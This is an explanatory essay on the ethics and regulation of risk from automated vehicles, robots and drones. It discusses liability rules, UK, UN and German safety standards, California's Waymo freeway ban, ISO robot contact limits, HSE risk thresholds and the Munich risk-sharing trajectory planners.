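Under the Hand formula, a company whose cars pass a million cyclists to avoid a longer delay owes nothing to the two it injures, because none of the passes was negligent. George Fletcher thought negligence was the wrong test for such cases. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argued for strict liability when one person imposes a risk on another that is greater than, and different in kind from, the risk they face in return. People who impose such non-reciprocal risks should pay for the injuries they cause, even if they were careful. His clearest example is an aeroplane that crashes into a house, since the people in the house posed no comparable danger to the pilot. When two planes collide in the air, each has endangered the other about equally, so the victim has to prove fault.

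A cyclist can scratch a car but poses little danger to anyone inside it, so under Fletcher's test the company should pay each of the two injured cyclists $1.5 million, which works out to $3 per pass. Germany's Road Traffic Act comes close to this rule. A car's keeper must generally compensate people the car injures even if nobody drove carelessly, except in cases of *force majeure*.

Strict liability determines who pays for injuries, but does not necessarily forbid the risk that causes them. A risk-neutral company that pays for every injury will wait nine minutes behind the cyclist and then pass, as it would under the Hand formula. But under strict liability, the company's own attitude to risk also affects what it does. A cautious company may wait longer to avoid a large award, while one close to bankruptcy may gamble because it could never pay the award. Fletcher's rule therefore addresses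 the complaint that cyclists bear the losses from risks taken for other people's convenience, but it needs to be combined with a limit on conduct.

### As safe as which driver?

Rules for automated vehicles have mostly adopted the reasonable person standard. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that this is already the legal benchmark for human driving. In Britain, a person who drives below that standard commits careless driving.

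The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier considered two alternatives to the "careful and competent" driver standard: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and one who is better than average. The department prefers "careful and competent" to the average because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one that could be measured, and because requiring more than international rules do could delay cars that might save lives.

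This standard was negotiated. When an earlier government proposed the same one, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it, some because they thought it was too low and others because they doubted the cars could meet it. Industry respondents told the department that a higher standard was neither realistic nor measurable. They may be right, but they would also have to pay to meet it.

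The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles were still a draft in late November, when Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) reported a complaint from the motor trade that they omit the skills of people who repair the cars. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

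*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the international rules in force at the time, including UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated cars that still need a driver on call, and the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles. Both regulations define "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, but neither defines risk itself.

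German law is less consistent. Nolte and colleagues found that one provision forbids automated vehicles from endangering life and limb at all, which would ban the vehicles if taken literally. Another allows the general risk typical of local traffic, and a third requires evidence that the vehicles are safer than human-driven ones.

These differences can decide whether a company may sell a car. Suppose average drivers seriously injure 3 cyclists for every million times they pass one, careful and competent drivers injure 1.5, and an automated car injures 2, and that these ratios hold for the rest of their driving.

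| Rule | The car's risk is compared with | Does the car comply? |
|---|---|---|
| UN No. 157 and EU 2022 | a competently and carefully driven car | no |
| UK Act of 2024 | careful and competent drivers | no |
| German ban on endangering people | no danger at all | no |
| German rule on local traffic | the usual risk on local roads | yes |
| German rule on test evidence | human-driven vehicles | yes |

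In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs lists it as UN Regulation No. 185, and the Department for Transport expected it to take effect in early 2027. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and, in the words of UN News (2026), "match or exceed" a competent human driver.

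Officials and engineers were still arguing about what these terms meant a few weeks before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal from SAE, an engineers' association, that a fault in performance should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one. It also records a UK proposal that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the "competent and careful" standard, either by modelling a reference driver or by listing behaviours. If regulators accept whatever explanation they receive, each manufacturer will partly set its own standard of care.

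Checking that a fleet meets the standard is also hard. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives a UK rate of about one road death per 192 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 575 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it was no deadlier than the average driver. The death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania is about five times that on the safest, so a company can make its fleet look safer by choosing safer roads. The Department for Transport cites the lack of data as one reason for not setting a numerical target.

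A more basic weakness of an overall comparison is that it doesn't apply to any single action. A fleet that was much safer than human drivers at junctions could pass cyclists recklessly and still pose less total risk than they do. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that kill 90 per cent fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but where every death is caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. They doubt that the public would accept this, so they hold that a computer driver must also avoid negligence. Overall figures can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another.

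The UK draft partly provides a way to judge single actions, because it describes how a careful driver behaves instead of using statistics. Its first principle is that vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. Under the Code, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 miles an hour, and wait behind if they can't. On the narrow road, the car therefore waits, whether that takes 40 seconds or 13.5 minutes and whatever the passenger or the cyclist thinks about risk. The rule is easy to program and check, but it is crude because the same gap applies to a steady adult and a wobbling child, so the draft adds a separate duty of consideration towards the people most at risk.

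### California and the freeways

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, from driving without a human on the state's freeways. The department declared the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

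Waymo called its cars' entries into construction zones "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody had been hurt. The DMV called them "recurring incursions" in a statement quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May over the same problem, reported more than a dozen entries to federal regulators in June, and gradually resumed the service from late July, but its corrections had evidently not worked.

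Waymo's overall record is very good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, which show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68 per cent (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The difference ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

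These totals are weak evidence about freeway construction zones, which make up a tiny part of the mileage. Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in California only in November 2025. The lack of injuries is weak evidence too. If every entry into a closure had a 1 in 3 chance of hurting a worker, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance that three independent entries hurt no one.

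If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers also holds on freeways, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis because of the ban will put themselves and others in more danger. The DMV has published no calculation that weighs this against the risk to road workers. It will lift the ban when Waymo proves that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has not set a date or said what failure rate would count as reliable. The limit therefore reflects the regulator's judgement about one kind of danger, much as the US recall of Tesla's rolling-stop function did. That judgement seems sound here, because Waymo had already tried to fix the fault and failed. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states, where California's order has no force.

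### How hard a robot may hit someone

Factories traditionally kept robots behind fences. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization published limits on contact for robots that share a workspace with people, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated that specification's guidance on collaborative work. The revised standard refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is otherwise safe to work beside becomes dangerous when it holds a knife.

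The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small metal surface against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person first felt pain. The specification sets the limit for each point at the 75th percentile of these results, so about three quarters of the volunteers had already begun to feel pain when the pressure reached it.

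The specification's limits on force cover larger regions of the body and come from a review of 188 published sources. They are meant to prevent even minor injuries such as bruises. For the hand and the chest, the limit is 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms) if the robot traps the person, and twice that for a brief knock from which the person can recoil. The specification advises against any contact with the head.

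Engineers convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a weight on a spring:

v = F / √(μs), where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F the force limit, s the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ the effective masses of the body part and the robot. The specification gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, and a chest 40 kilograms and 25,000. For a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms and a limit of 280 newtons, the results are

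hand: μ = 0.58 kg, v = 1.35 metres a second

chest: μ = 10.9 kg, v = 0.54 metres a second

The hand is light and moves out of the way, so the robot may travel more than twice as fast where only hands can reach it.

This limit is tied more directly to the bodies of the people at risk than any other discussed here. But the volunteers reported only when something began to hurt, not whether they would agree to be hit. Someone may tolerate a painful knock once a year but object to one every hour, and the experiment didn't measure such opinions. The committee decided what was acceptable when it chose the 75th percentile. Had it chosen the 10th, nine in ten volunteers would have felt no pain, but the robots would have had to be slower or softer. The delivery robot case involved a similar choice among the attitudes of five pedestrians.

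The figures also suit factory workers better than pedestrians. The volunteers were healthy adults, and an employer can train its workers and ask them to report injuries. A delivery robot may bump into a toddler or someone with brittle bones, and an average adult's pain threshold is a poor guide to what is safe for them.

### Drones over people

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also limits the harm a drone can do if it hits someone. Its 2021 rules allow small drones to fly over people who aren't taking part in the flight only if the drones belong to one of four categories. The first category covers drones weighing up to 250 grams. Drones in the second may be heavier, but must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy, about the energy of a one-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. The third category raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds,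 equivalent to dropping the same weight from about 3.5 metres. Drones in these three categories must have no exposed rotors that could cut skin. The fourth category covers drones with an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA assesses individually.

The two energy limits also come with different rules about whom a drone may fly over. Drones in the third category may not fly over open-air crowds. They may stay above people only at a closed or restricted site where everyone has been told about the flight, and elsewhere they may only pass over people. Notice is less than consent, but it gives people a chance to stay away, and the FAA in effect treats people who have been told as accepting the risk of a harder blow.

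In 2016, an official committee with many industry members proposed defining the second and third categories by the chance that an impact would cause a serious injury, with ceilings of 1 and 30 per cent respectively. The FAA chose impact energy instead because manufacturers can test for it more easily. The lower figure, 11 foot-pounds, was already a threshold in US rules on debris from rocket launches. Engineers can measure how badly a given impact injures a person, but negotiation and precedent determined the acceptable level of injury, and the people under the drones had little part in setting it.

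A limit on the harm from each impact also does not limit the number of impacts. If a drone of the third kind had a 1 in a million chance of hitting someone on each flight, and 30 per cent of impacts caused serious injury, a million flights would have about a 26 per cent chance of seriously injuring at least one person. A hundred million flights would seriously injure about 30 people on average, even if every drone complied with the rule.

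### One in a thousand and one in ten thousand

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, limits the total risk to each person. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treats an annual risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most that is tolerable for workers, and about 1 in 10,000 as the most for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these levels, it considers a risk tolerable only if those responsible have reduced it as low as is reasonably practicable.

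An annual limit accounts for the build-up of small risks that a limit on each manoeuvre misses. The commuter whom cars pass 1,250 times a year has a 1 in 400 chance of serious injury each year. If one in twenty of those injuries is fatal, the commuter's annual risk of death is 1 in 8,000. That is above the limit for the public, although the risk of death from each pass is only 1 in 10 million. The same annual risk would be well within the limit for a worker in a depot full of automated vehicles.

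The limit for workers allows ten times as much risk as the limit for the public. This can be defended on the grounds that workers receive wages, training and some say over safety, and can in principle leave. These reasons are good for a well-paid diver but weaker for someone whose town has one employer. HSE first set out the figures in 1988, in a paper on nuclear power. It based the workers' limit on the risk that people in the most dangerous ordinary occupations already ran, then judged that the public's should be at least ten times lower and observed that the result was close to the average risk of dying in a road accident. About 1,600 people now die on Britain's roads each year, or roughly 1 in 40,000. If the comparison with road deaths were the justification for the public's limit, that limit should have fallen to a quarter of its original level.

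Reasoning from existing risks also assumes that people accept the risks they live with. Miners and fishermen may have had no safer way to earn a living, and pedestrians cannot opt out of traffic. HSE acknowledges that its upper limits rarely matter in practice, because most industries keep risks well below them. The requirement to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable has more effect.

Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), British employers have had to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This requires more than the Hand formula does. HSE has no fixed ratio, but its guidance cites factors put forward at the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under those factors, an employer could have to spend up to three times the benefit where workers were at risk, about twice where the risk to the public was low, and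 about ten times where it was higher. Workplace law does not govern how the car treats the cyclist, but the factors show how much difference a similar rule would make.

| Disproportion factor | The $3 of expected harm counts as | Longest time the car waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Hand formula) | $3 | 9 minutes |
| 2 | $6 | 18 minutes |
| 3 | $9 | 27 minutes |
| 10 | $30 | 90 minutes |

A factor of 2 has the same effect as an impartial decision-maker with k = 2, but it does not come from studying anyone's attitude to risk. It puts the burden of doubt on whoever creates the danger, which is easier to defend to a cyclist than a claim about how cautious cyclists are. It also applies equally to bold and timid companies, and a regulator can raise it when the people at risk do not share in the benefit.

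## How risk should be shared among the people exposed

A disproportion factor makes a car more careful around a cyclist, but it doesn't determine what the car should do when protecting the cyclist endangers someone else. A car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to oncoming traffic, and one that brakes hard may get hit from behind. Each path the car could take divides the danger differently, so its designers need to decide how to divide it fairly as well as how much is acceptable.

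### Diamond's coin toss

The simplest policy is to minimise the total expected harm. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a problem with it, in reply to John Harsanyi, who had argued that a society should rank risky policies by the expected total of people's utilities. Diamond's point can be put in terms of a delivery robot that must pass close to either Nora or Sam on a narrow pavement. Whoever it passes faces a 1 in a million chance of a $1.5 million injury, an expected harm of $1.50. If the robot tosses a fair coin to decide, the expected harm is

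½ × 1.50 + ½ × 1.50 = $1.50

This is the same as if the robot had simply picked Nora. Expected utility therefore gives no reason to toss the coin. Yet Diamond thought the toss was clearly better, because it gives both people a fair chance.

A dislike of unequal outcomes would not change the result, since one person bears the whole risk however the coin lands. Caution would not change it either, because Buchak's function r matters only when one outcome is better than another, and here the two are equally good. No attitude to risk can therefore account for the fairness that Diamond had in mind.

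Defenders of expected utility can reply that being picked by a fair toss is a different outcome from being picked by someone's whim. This reply rescues the theory but carries the same danger as the appeal to regret in Allais's case. Another objection is that anyone who prefers the toss to either result should want to toss again once the coin has picked Nora. The usual answer, which seems right, is that Nora has already had her fair chance.

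The problem is practical for a robot that makes the same trip every morning. Suppose Nora's side is slightly shorter and so a cent cheaper. A robot that minimises total cost will pass Nora on all 300 working days, giving her a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,300 and Sam none. Alternating between them would cost an extra $1.50 a year and halve her risk.

### Three ways to divide a risk

People cannot take turns bearing a risk that they face together only once. Suppose a car has a passenger inside, a cyclist beside it and a pedestrian near the kerb, and can choose between three manoeuvres. The table gives each person's expected harm under each.

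| | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | Largest | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | $0 | $1 | $8 | $9 | $8 | $5.33 |
| **Slow down** | $2 | $4 | $5 | $11 | $5 | $2.00 |
| **Swerve right** | $6 | $6 | $6 | $18 | $6 | $0.00 |

*Minimising total risk* means the car keeps left, for a total of $9, although the pedestrian bears nearly all of it. *Equality* means making people's risks as similar as possible, so the car swerves right. *Priority to the worst off* means reducing the largest risk anyone faces, so the car slows down.

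Equality gives the least plausible answer here, because it favors swerving even though slowing down is better for all three people. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It shows that equality can't be the only consideration, though it could still be one among several. Priority to the worst off avoids this problem, since it depends on how much danger the pedestrian faces and not on the gap between the pedestrian and the others. Its strictest version is also hard to accept, because it would raise the risk to the passenger and the cyclist almost to the pedestrian's level in exchange for a tiny reduction in the pedestrian's risk.

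A more moderate version gives extra weight to larger risks without ignoring smaller ones. Buchak's veil of ignorance provides one way to choose that weight. Imagine someone who has an equal chance of being any of the three people, and treat each person's expected harm as the outcome. Then

REU(keep left) = −8 + 7 × (⅔)^k + (⅓)^k

REU(slow down) = −5 + (⅔)^k + 2 × (⅓)^k

A risk-neutral chooser keeps left, and anyone with k above about 1.57 slows down. A cautious chooser behind the veil therefore favours whoever faces the most danger. Contractualists reach the same result by comparing people's objections one at a time. However, this standard of caution is shared and does not depend on how the actual passenger, cyclist or pedestrian feels about risk.

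### The Munich planner

Engineers in Munich have built versions of all three principles into software that steers a car. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; journal version 2023) describes a planner that repeats four steps as the car drives.

1. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user it has detected.
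2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It scores the paths in the best level that has any.
4. The car starts along the path with the lowest cost, and the planner begins again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go, and the spread of its predictions gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a model fitted to US crash records, which estimates the chance that a collision will cause a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly each party's speed changes:

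change in speed = (other party's mass ÷ combined mass) × speed at which they meet

If a 1,500-kilogram car collides at 10 metres a second with a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms including the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres a second and the car's by about 0.6. The model also treats people who are not enclosed in a vehicle separately, because the same change in speed injures them more. It ignores age and sex, as official ethics committees recommend.

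The maximum acceptable risk is a limit that an action may exceed only when nothing safer is available. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car that may not overtake a group of cyclists because it can stay behind them. In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger simulates a car behind a slow scooter on a road with heavy oncoming traffic. With no limit, the car overtakes, because the planner accepts more risk the further the car falls below its target speed. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, it stays behind. The 2 in a million risk to the cyclist in the earlier example is 20 times that limit, so the car would wait the whole 13.5 minutes.

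When valid paths exist, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress. When none exists, it considers only risk. The cost for risk is

J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

J_B is the average risk across road users, J_E is the average difference between their risks, and J_M depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer. The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set how much each principle counts. Choosing among the three manoeuvres, a planner that used only J_B and J_E would slow down if w_B and w_E were equal, keep left if w_B were more than five times w_E, and swerve right if w_B were less than about 0.86 times w_E.

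Unlike the priority principle in the table, J_M ignores probability. A possible serious injury to the cyclist counts equally against passing whether its odds are 2 in a million or 2 in ten. The planner makes this term smaller by raising the harm to a power, but the term still ignores the odds. Anyone who thinks tiny risks are sometimes worth taking has reason to give J_M a low weight.

The last term, J_R, is a discount for responsibility. Each road user gets a number r, from 0 to just under 1, and the planner subtracts that share of their risk. Someone with r = 0.4 is meant to count at 60 per cent in the average, so r reduces what this discussion has called the weight on others. Road users get a higher r if they break traffic rules. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small r because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. A driver's position can also affect r, since the driver behind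 is normally responsible for a rear-end collision.

The designers hope the discount will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop, but they concede that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. In the Tempe crash, Elaine Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, so a discount for rule-breaking could also have reduced the weight given to her safety. The car's designers had already failed to plan for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

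The formula also needs a correction. Geisslinger and colleagues want to ensure that the planner never endangers a responsible person for no benefit. But in their 2022 equations, J_B divides the risks by the number of road users and J_R does not. With three road users and r = 0.5, the responsible person's risk has a combined weight of ⅓ − ½ = −⅙ in these two terms, so the planner's cost falls as that person's risk rises. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would fix this.

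### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations, giving its principles equal weights. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which doesn't consider risk. Among the 100 highest risks that each planner produced, the risks to the car itself were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to other people were much lower under the ethical one, especially for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

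The thesis repeats the comparison using weights that Geisslinger took from an online survey: 0.53 for the average, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the greatest harm. It also tests each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from simulated accidents, with the figures for other vehicles calculated by subtraction.

| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
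| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three combined | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56 per cent and raised harm to its own passengers by about 6 per cent. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the car. But harm to people in other vehicles rose by about a third, and the absolute increase was twice as large for them as for the car's own passengers. One could reasonably object that these people had not chosen a car with this software. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that when companies program their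 cars for conflicts with human-driven vehicles, they should consider how fairly risk is distributed as well as the number of injuries.

Most of the benefit to vulnerable road users came from counting their risk at all. The planner that minimised only the average risk protected them almost as well as the combined planner (1.58 against 1.50) and had the lowest total. Equalising risk protected them most but raised the total by more than a third. Minimising the greatest harm, which is supposed to help the worst off, was nearly as bad overall as ignoring risk, and worse for vulnerable road users than the selfish planner.

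These results are only suggestive. Many of the scenarios are deliberately dangerous, and accidents were few. The other road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does, so the researchers could not test the responsibility term. The harm to the car also includes collisions with things like road boundaries. When the Technical University of Munich (2023) announced the planner, its researchers had tested it only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle.

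Geisslinger and colleagues did not recommend particular weights or a limit. They wanted these to come from a social consensus among all road users, since countries, cultures and individuals may disagree. That is sensible for engineers, but it leaves open most of what the planner would do in practice. Geisslinger later acknowledged that averaging people's survey answers produces a compromise, not something everyone can agree to.

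A stricter limit can increase the average risk. When Geisslinger added a limit to the standard planner, tightening it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raised the average risk by about a fifth, probably because the car more often had no path that met the limit. With the combined planner, which weighs risk on every path, the same change lowered the average risk slightly. A limit seems to work best alongside a rule that also reduces the risks below it.

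### Objections to the mixture

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized the planner in a comment, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they object that the planner uses some of the principles out of context and that the principles may directly conflict in certain scenarios.

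The principles conflict in practice. Geisslinger compared the paths chosen under each principle alone and found scenarios in which they were on average more than ten metres apart after two seconds. But he sees such conflicts as the reason to use several principles, because each alone gives some absurd answers. In one of his examples, equality alone would mean choosing certain and maximal harm to two people over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one of them. A weighted sum can settle these conflicts, so they are not a decisive objection, but the designers still have to explain why the weights are right.

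The complaint about context is stronger. The Munich team cites the philosopher John Rawls for its greatest-harm term, but Rawls proposed giving priority to the worst off when designing a society's basic institutions, which affect people's prospects over a whole life. The person who could suffer the greatest harm in a single manoeuvre may be rich, healthy and very unlikely to be hit. Giving that person priority needs some other justification, and the simulations provide little.

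Geisslinger also considered letting the planner choose at random, which Diamond's example might support. He rejected the idea because the car might then not follow the best path, which would be difficult to justify. That is a good reason when one path is better than the others, but the options in Diamond's example are equally good, so choosing at random would not lead to a worse one.

### The collective planner

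Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to its own car. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in front. The car's sensors may show plenty of room, but the other driver hasn't seen the car coming, so the danger looks much greater from the driver's position. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side, but this seems mistaken, since its harm model accounts for both mass and protection.

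Their own planner estimates two risks for each pair of road users. One reflects how uncertain the car is about the other person's movements, and the other reflects how uncertain that person probably is about the car's. An *egoistic* planner minimises the first, an *altruistic* planner minimises the second, and a *collective* planner minimises the average of the two. All three also try to keep to their route and target speed. The other person's "perspective" covers what they can see and predict, not their attitude to risk, so a nervous driver and a relaxed one in the same position would get the same treatment.

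The researchers ran the planners in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 at a merge and 65 based on recorded traffic on a US highway. They repeated the altruistic and collective runs with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent.

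In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle reached the junction, while the collective car stopped to let that vehicle pass. Yielding caused very little delay overall: the collective car covered, on average, between about 1 per cent less and 2 per cent more distance than the egoistic car, depending on the setting. When others could easily predict its movements, the collective car sometimes drove more assertively, for example by merging into a narrow gap.

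The collective planner minimises combined risk and, as expected, did at least as well as the others on that measure. The altruistic planner produced the highest combined risk because it put its own car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. Planning that ignores the risk to a car's own passengers may therefore not even be good for bystanders.

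Several simplifying assumptions limit what these percentages can show:

- The researchers set other people's uncertainty about the car by hand, because models that could estimate it are at an early stage, and they gave everyone in a scenario the same level.
- The car assumes that others expect it to follow its planned path on average, although a driver with no view of the car may expect nothing of the kind.
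- Other road users never react to the car, and its movements never change the risk of a collision between two of them.
- Prediction errors follow a normal distribution, and errors in position, direction and speed are independent of one another.
- A simplified measure of severity, based on the energy of the collision, makes the two sides' risks more alike than they would really be.

The last of these probably leads the study to understate how much the two perspectives differ. The others could bias the results in either direction. The scenarios cover traffic at junctions, at merges and on a highway, so they provide little evidence about a cyclist on a narrow road. The study does support the more modest conclusion that a car can sometimes make other people noticeably safer with a small increase in its own risk.

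### Should passengers bear more of the risk?

The collective planner gives the same weight to the car's risk and to everyone else's. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2021) that passengers should often bear more of it. His argument is based on liability to harm. A person who is liable has less of a complaint if harm falls on them instead of on someone else. He thinks people become liable to some degree when they voluntarily do something that foreseeably creates danger and they had reasonable alternatives. Choosing to travel in a self-driving car typically meets these conditions, so other things being equal, the car should shift risk from bystanders to its passengers.

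Suppose the car can brake hard, with an expected harm of $4 to its passenger from the vehicle behind, or brake gently, with an expected harm of $3 to the cyclist. A car that minimises total risk brakes gently. If harm to the passenger counts for half as much because the passenger is liable, the $4 becomes $2 and the car should brake hard. Any reduction of more than a quarter gives the same result.

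A car's body and airbags protect its passengers, so shifting collision risk from the cyclist to the passenger usually reduces total harm, regardless of who is liable. Liability matters mainly when the passenger could also be badly hurt, for instance when the only way to avoid the cyclist is to move towards an oncoming truck.

One objection is that the cyclist also chose to travel and knew that roads are dangerous. But a bicycle creates very little danger for anyone else, and on Kauppinen's view, creating danger makes someone liable more than accepting it does. Fletcher's idea of non-reciprocal risk supports the same distinction.

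It is harder to decide what the passenger's choice should be compared with. Someone who takes a self-driving taxi instead of driving may have made the cyclist safer. It would be odd to hold that choice against them, although they could perhaps have taken a train and endangered the cyclist even less. A blind passenger in a town without buses may have had no reasonable alternative, and a child in the back seat made no choice at all. The car will rarely have this information. Kauppinen accepts the implication that if self-driving cars can't take such factors into account, there is a moral reason to restrict them or not to introduce them. That seems too strong if the cars prevent many injuries. A small, uniform preference for bystanders would be unfair to some passengers, but simple to apply and much less unfair than a preference for passengers.

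European law requires less than Kauppinen does. Geisslinger cites a 2022 EU rule under which a fully automated vehicle may not prioritize protecting the people inside it over protecting those outside. A car that treats both groups equally would comply.

Lawlor (2022) takes a stricter view in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others, even if it is right to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. He bases this on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed. The view protects uninvolved people from having someone else's danger redirected at them. Taken literally, though, it would forbid a swerve that saved a child's life at a 1 in a billion risk to a pedestrian further along the road. Avoiding this result would require a threshold below which risks are ignored,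 which is as hard to justify here as it was for rights against risk.

### When a safer fleet endangers someone

A fleet can also redistribute risk. Koopman and Widen warn about *risk transfer*, which occurs when a change lowers total risk but raises the risk to some group. They are particularly concerned about transfers to vulnerable people.

Two fleets illustrate what counts as a transfer. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance. Ten of these injure cyclists, and the other 90 injure only people in vehicles.

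| | People in vehicles | Cyclists | Total | Change for cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| Fleet A | 9 | 5 | 14 | 50% fewer |
| Fleet B | 3 | 15 | 18 | 50% more |

Fleet A makes everyone safer than before, so it transfers no risk, even though cyclists' share of the crashes rises from 10 to 36 per cent. Cyclists might still complain that most of the improvement went to people in vehicles. Fleet B does transfer risk, although its total is 82 per cent lower than the human drivers'.

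Whether a fleet transfers risk also depends on what it replaces. The combined Munich planner transferred risk to people in other vehicles compared with the selfish planner, but it made every group safer than the standard planner did. A transfer from cyclists to people with airbags is much easier to defend than the reverse, because people with airbags are better protected and their vehicles contribute more of the danger.

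Waymo's figure of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes up to June 2026 is the same as Fleet B's, so the total alone can't rule out a transfer of risk. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to that January. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent than for comparable human drivers, and those involving cyclists were 82 per cent less frequent. This is strong evidence against a transfer of risk to either group during that period.

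However, the breakdown covers only about a fifth of the mileage in the 2026 total and predates Waymo's public freeway service. Cyclist crashes are also rare, so a percentage for cyclists is less certain than one for all injuries.

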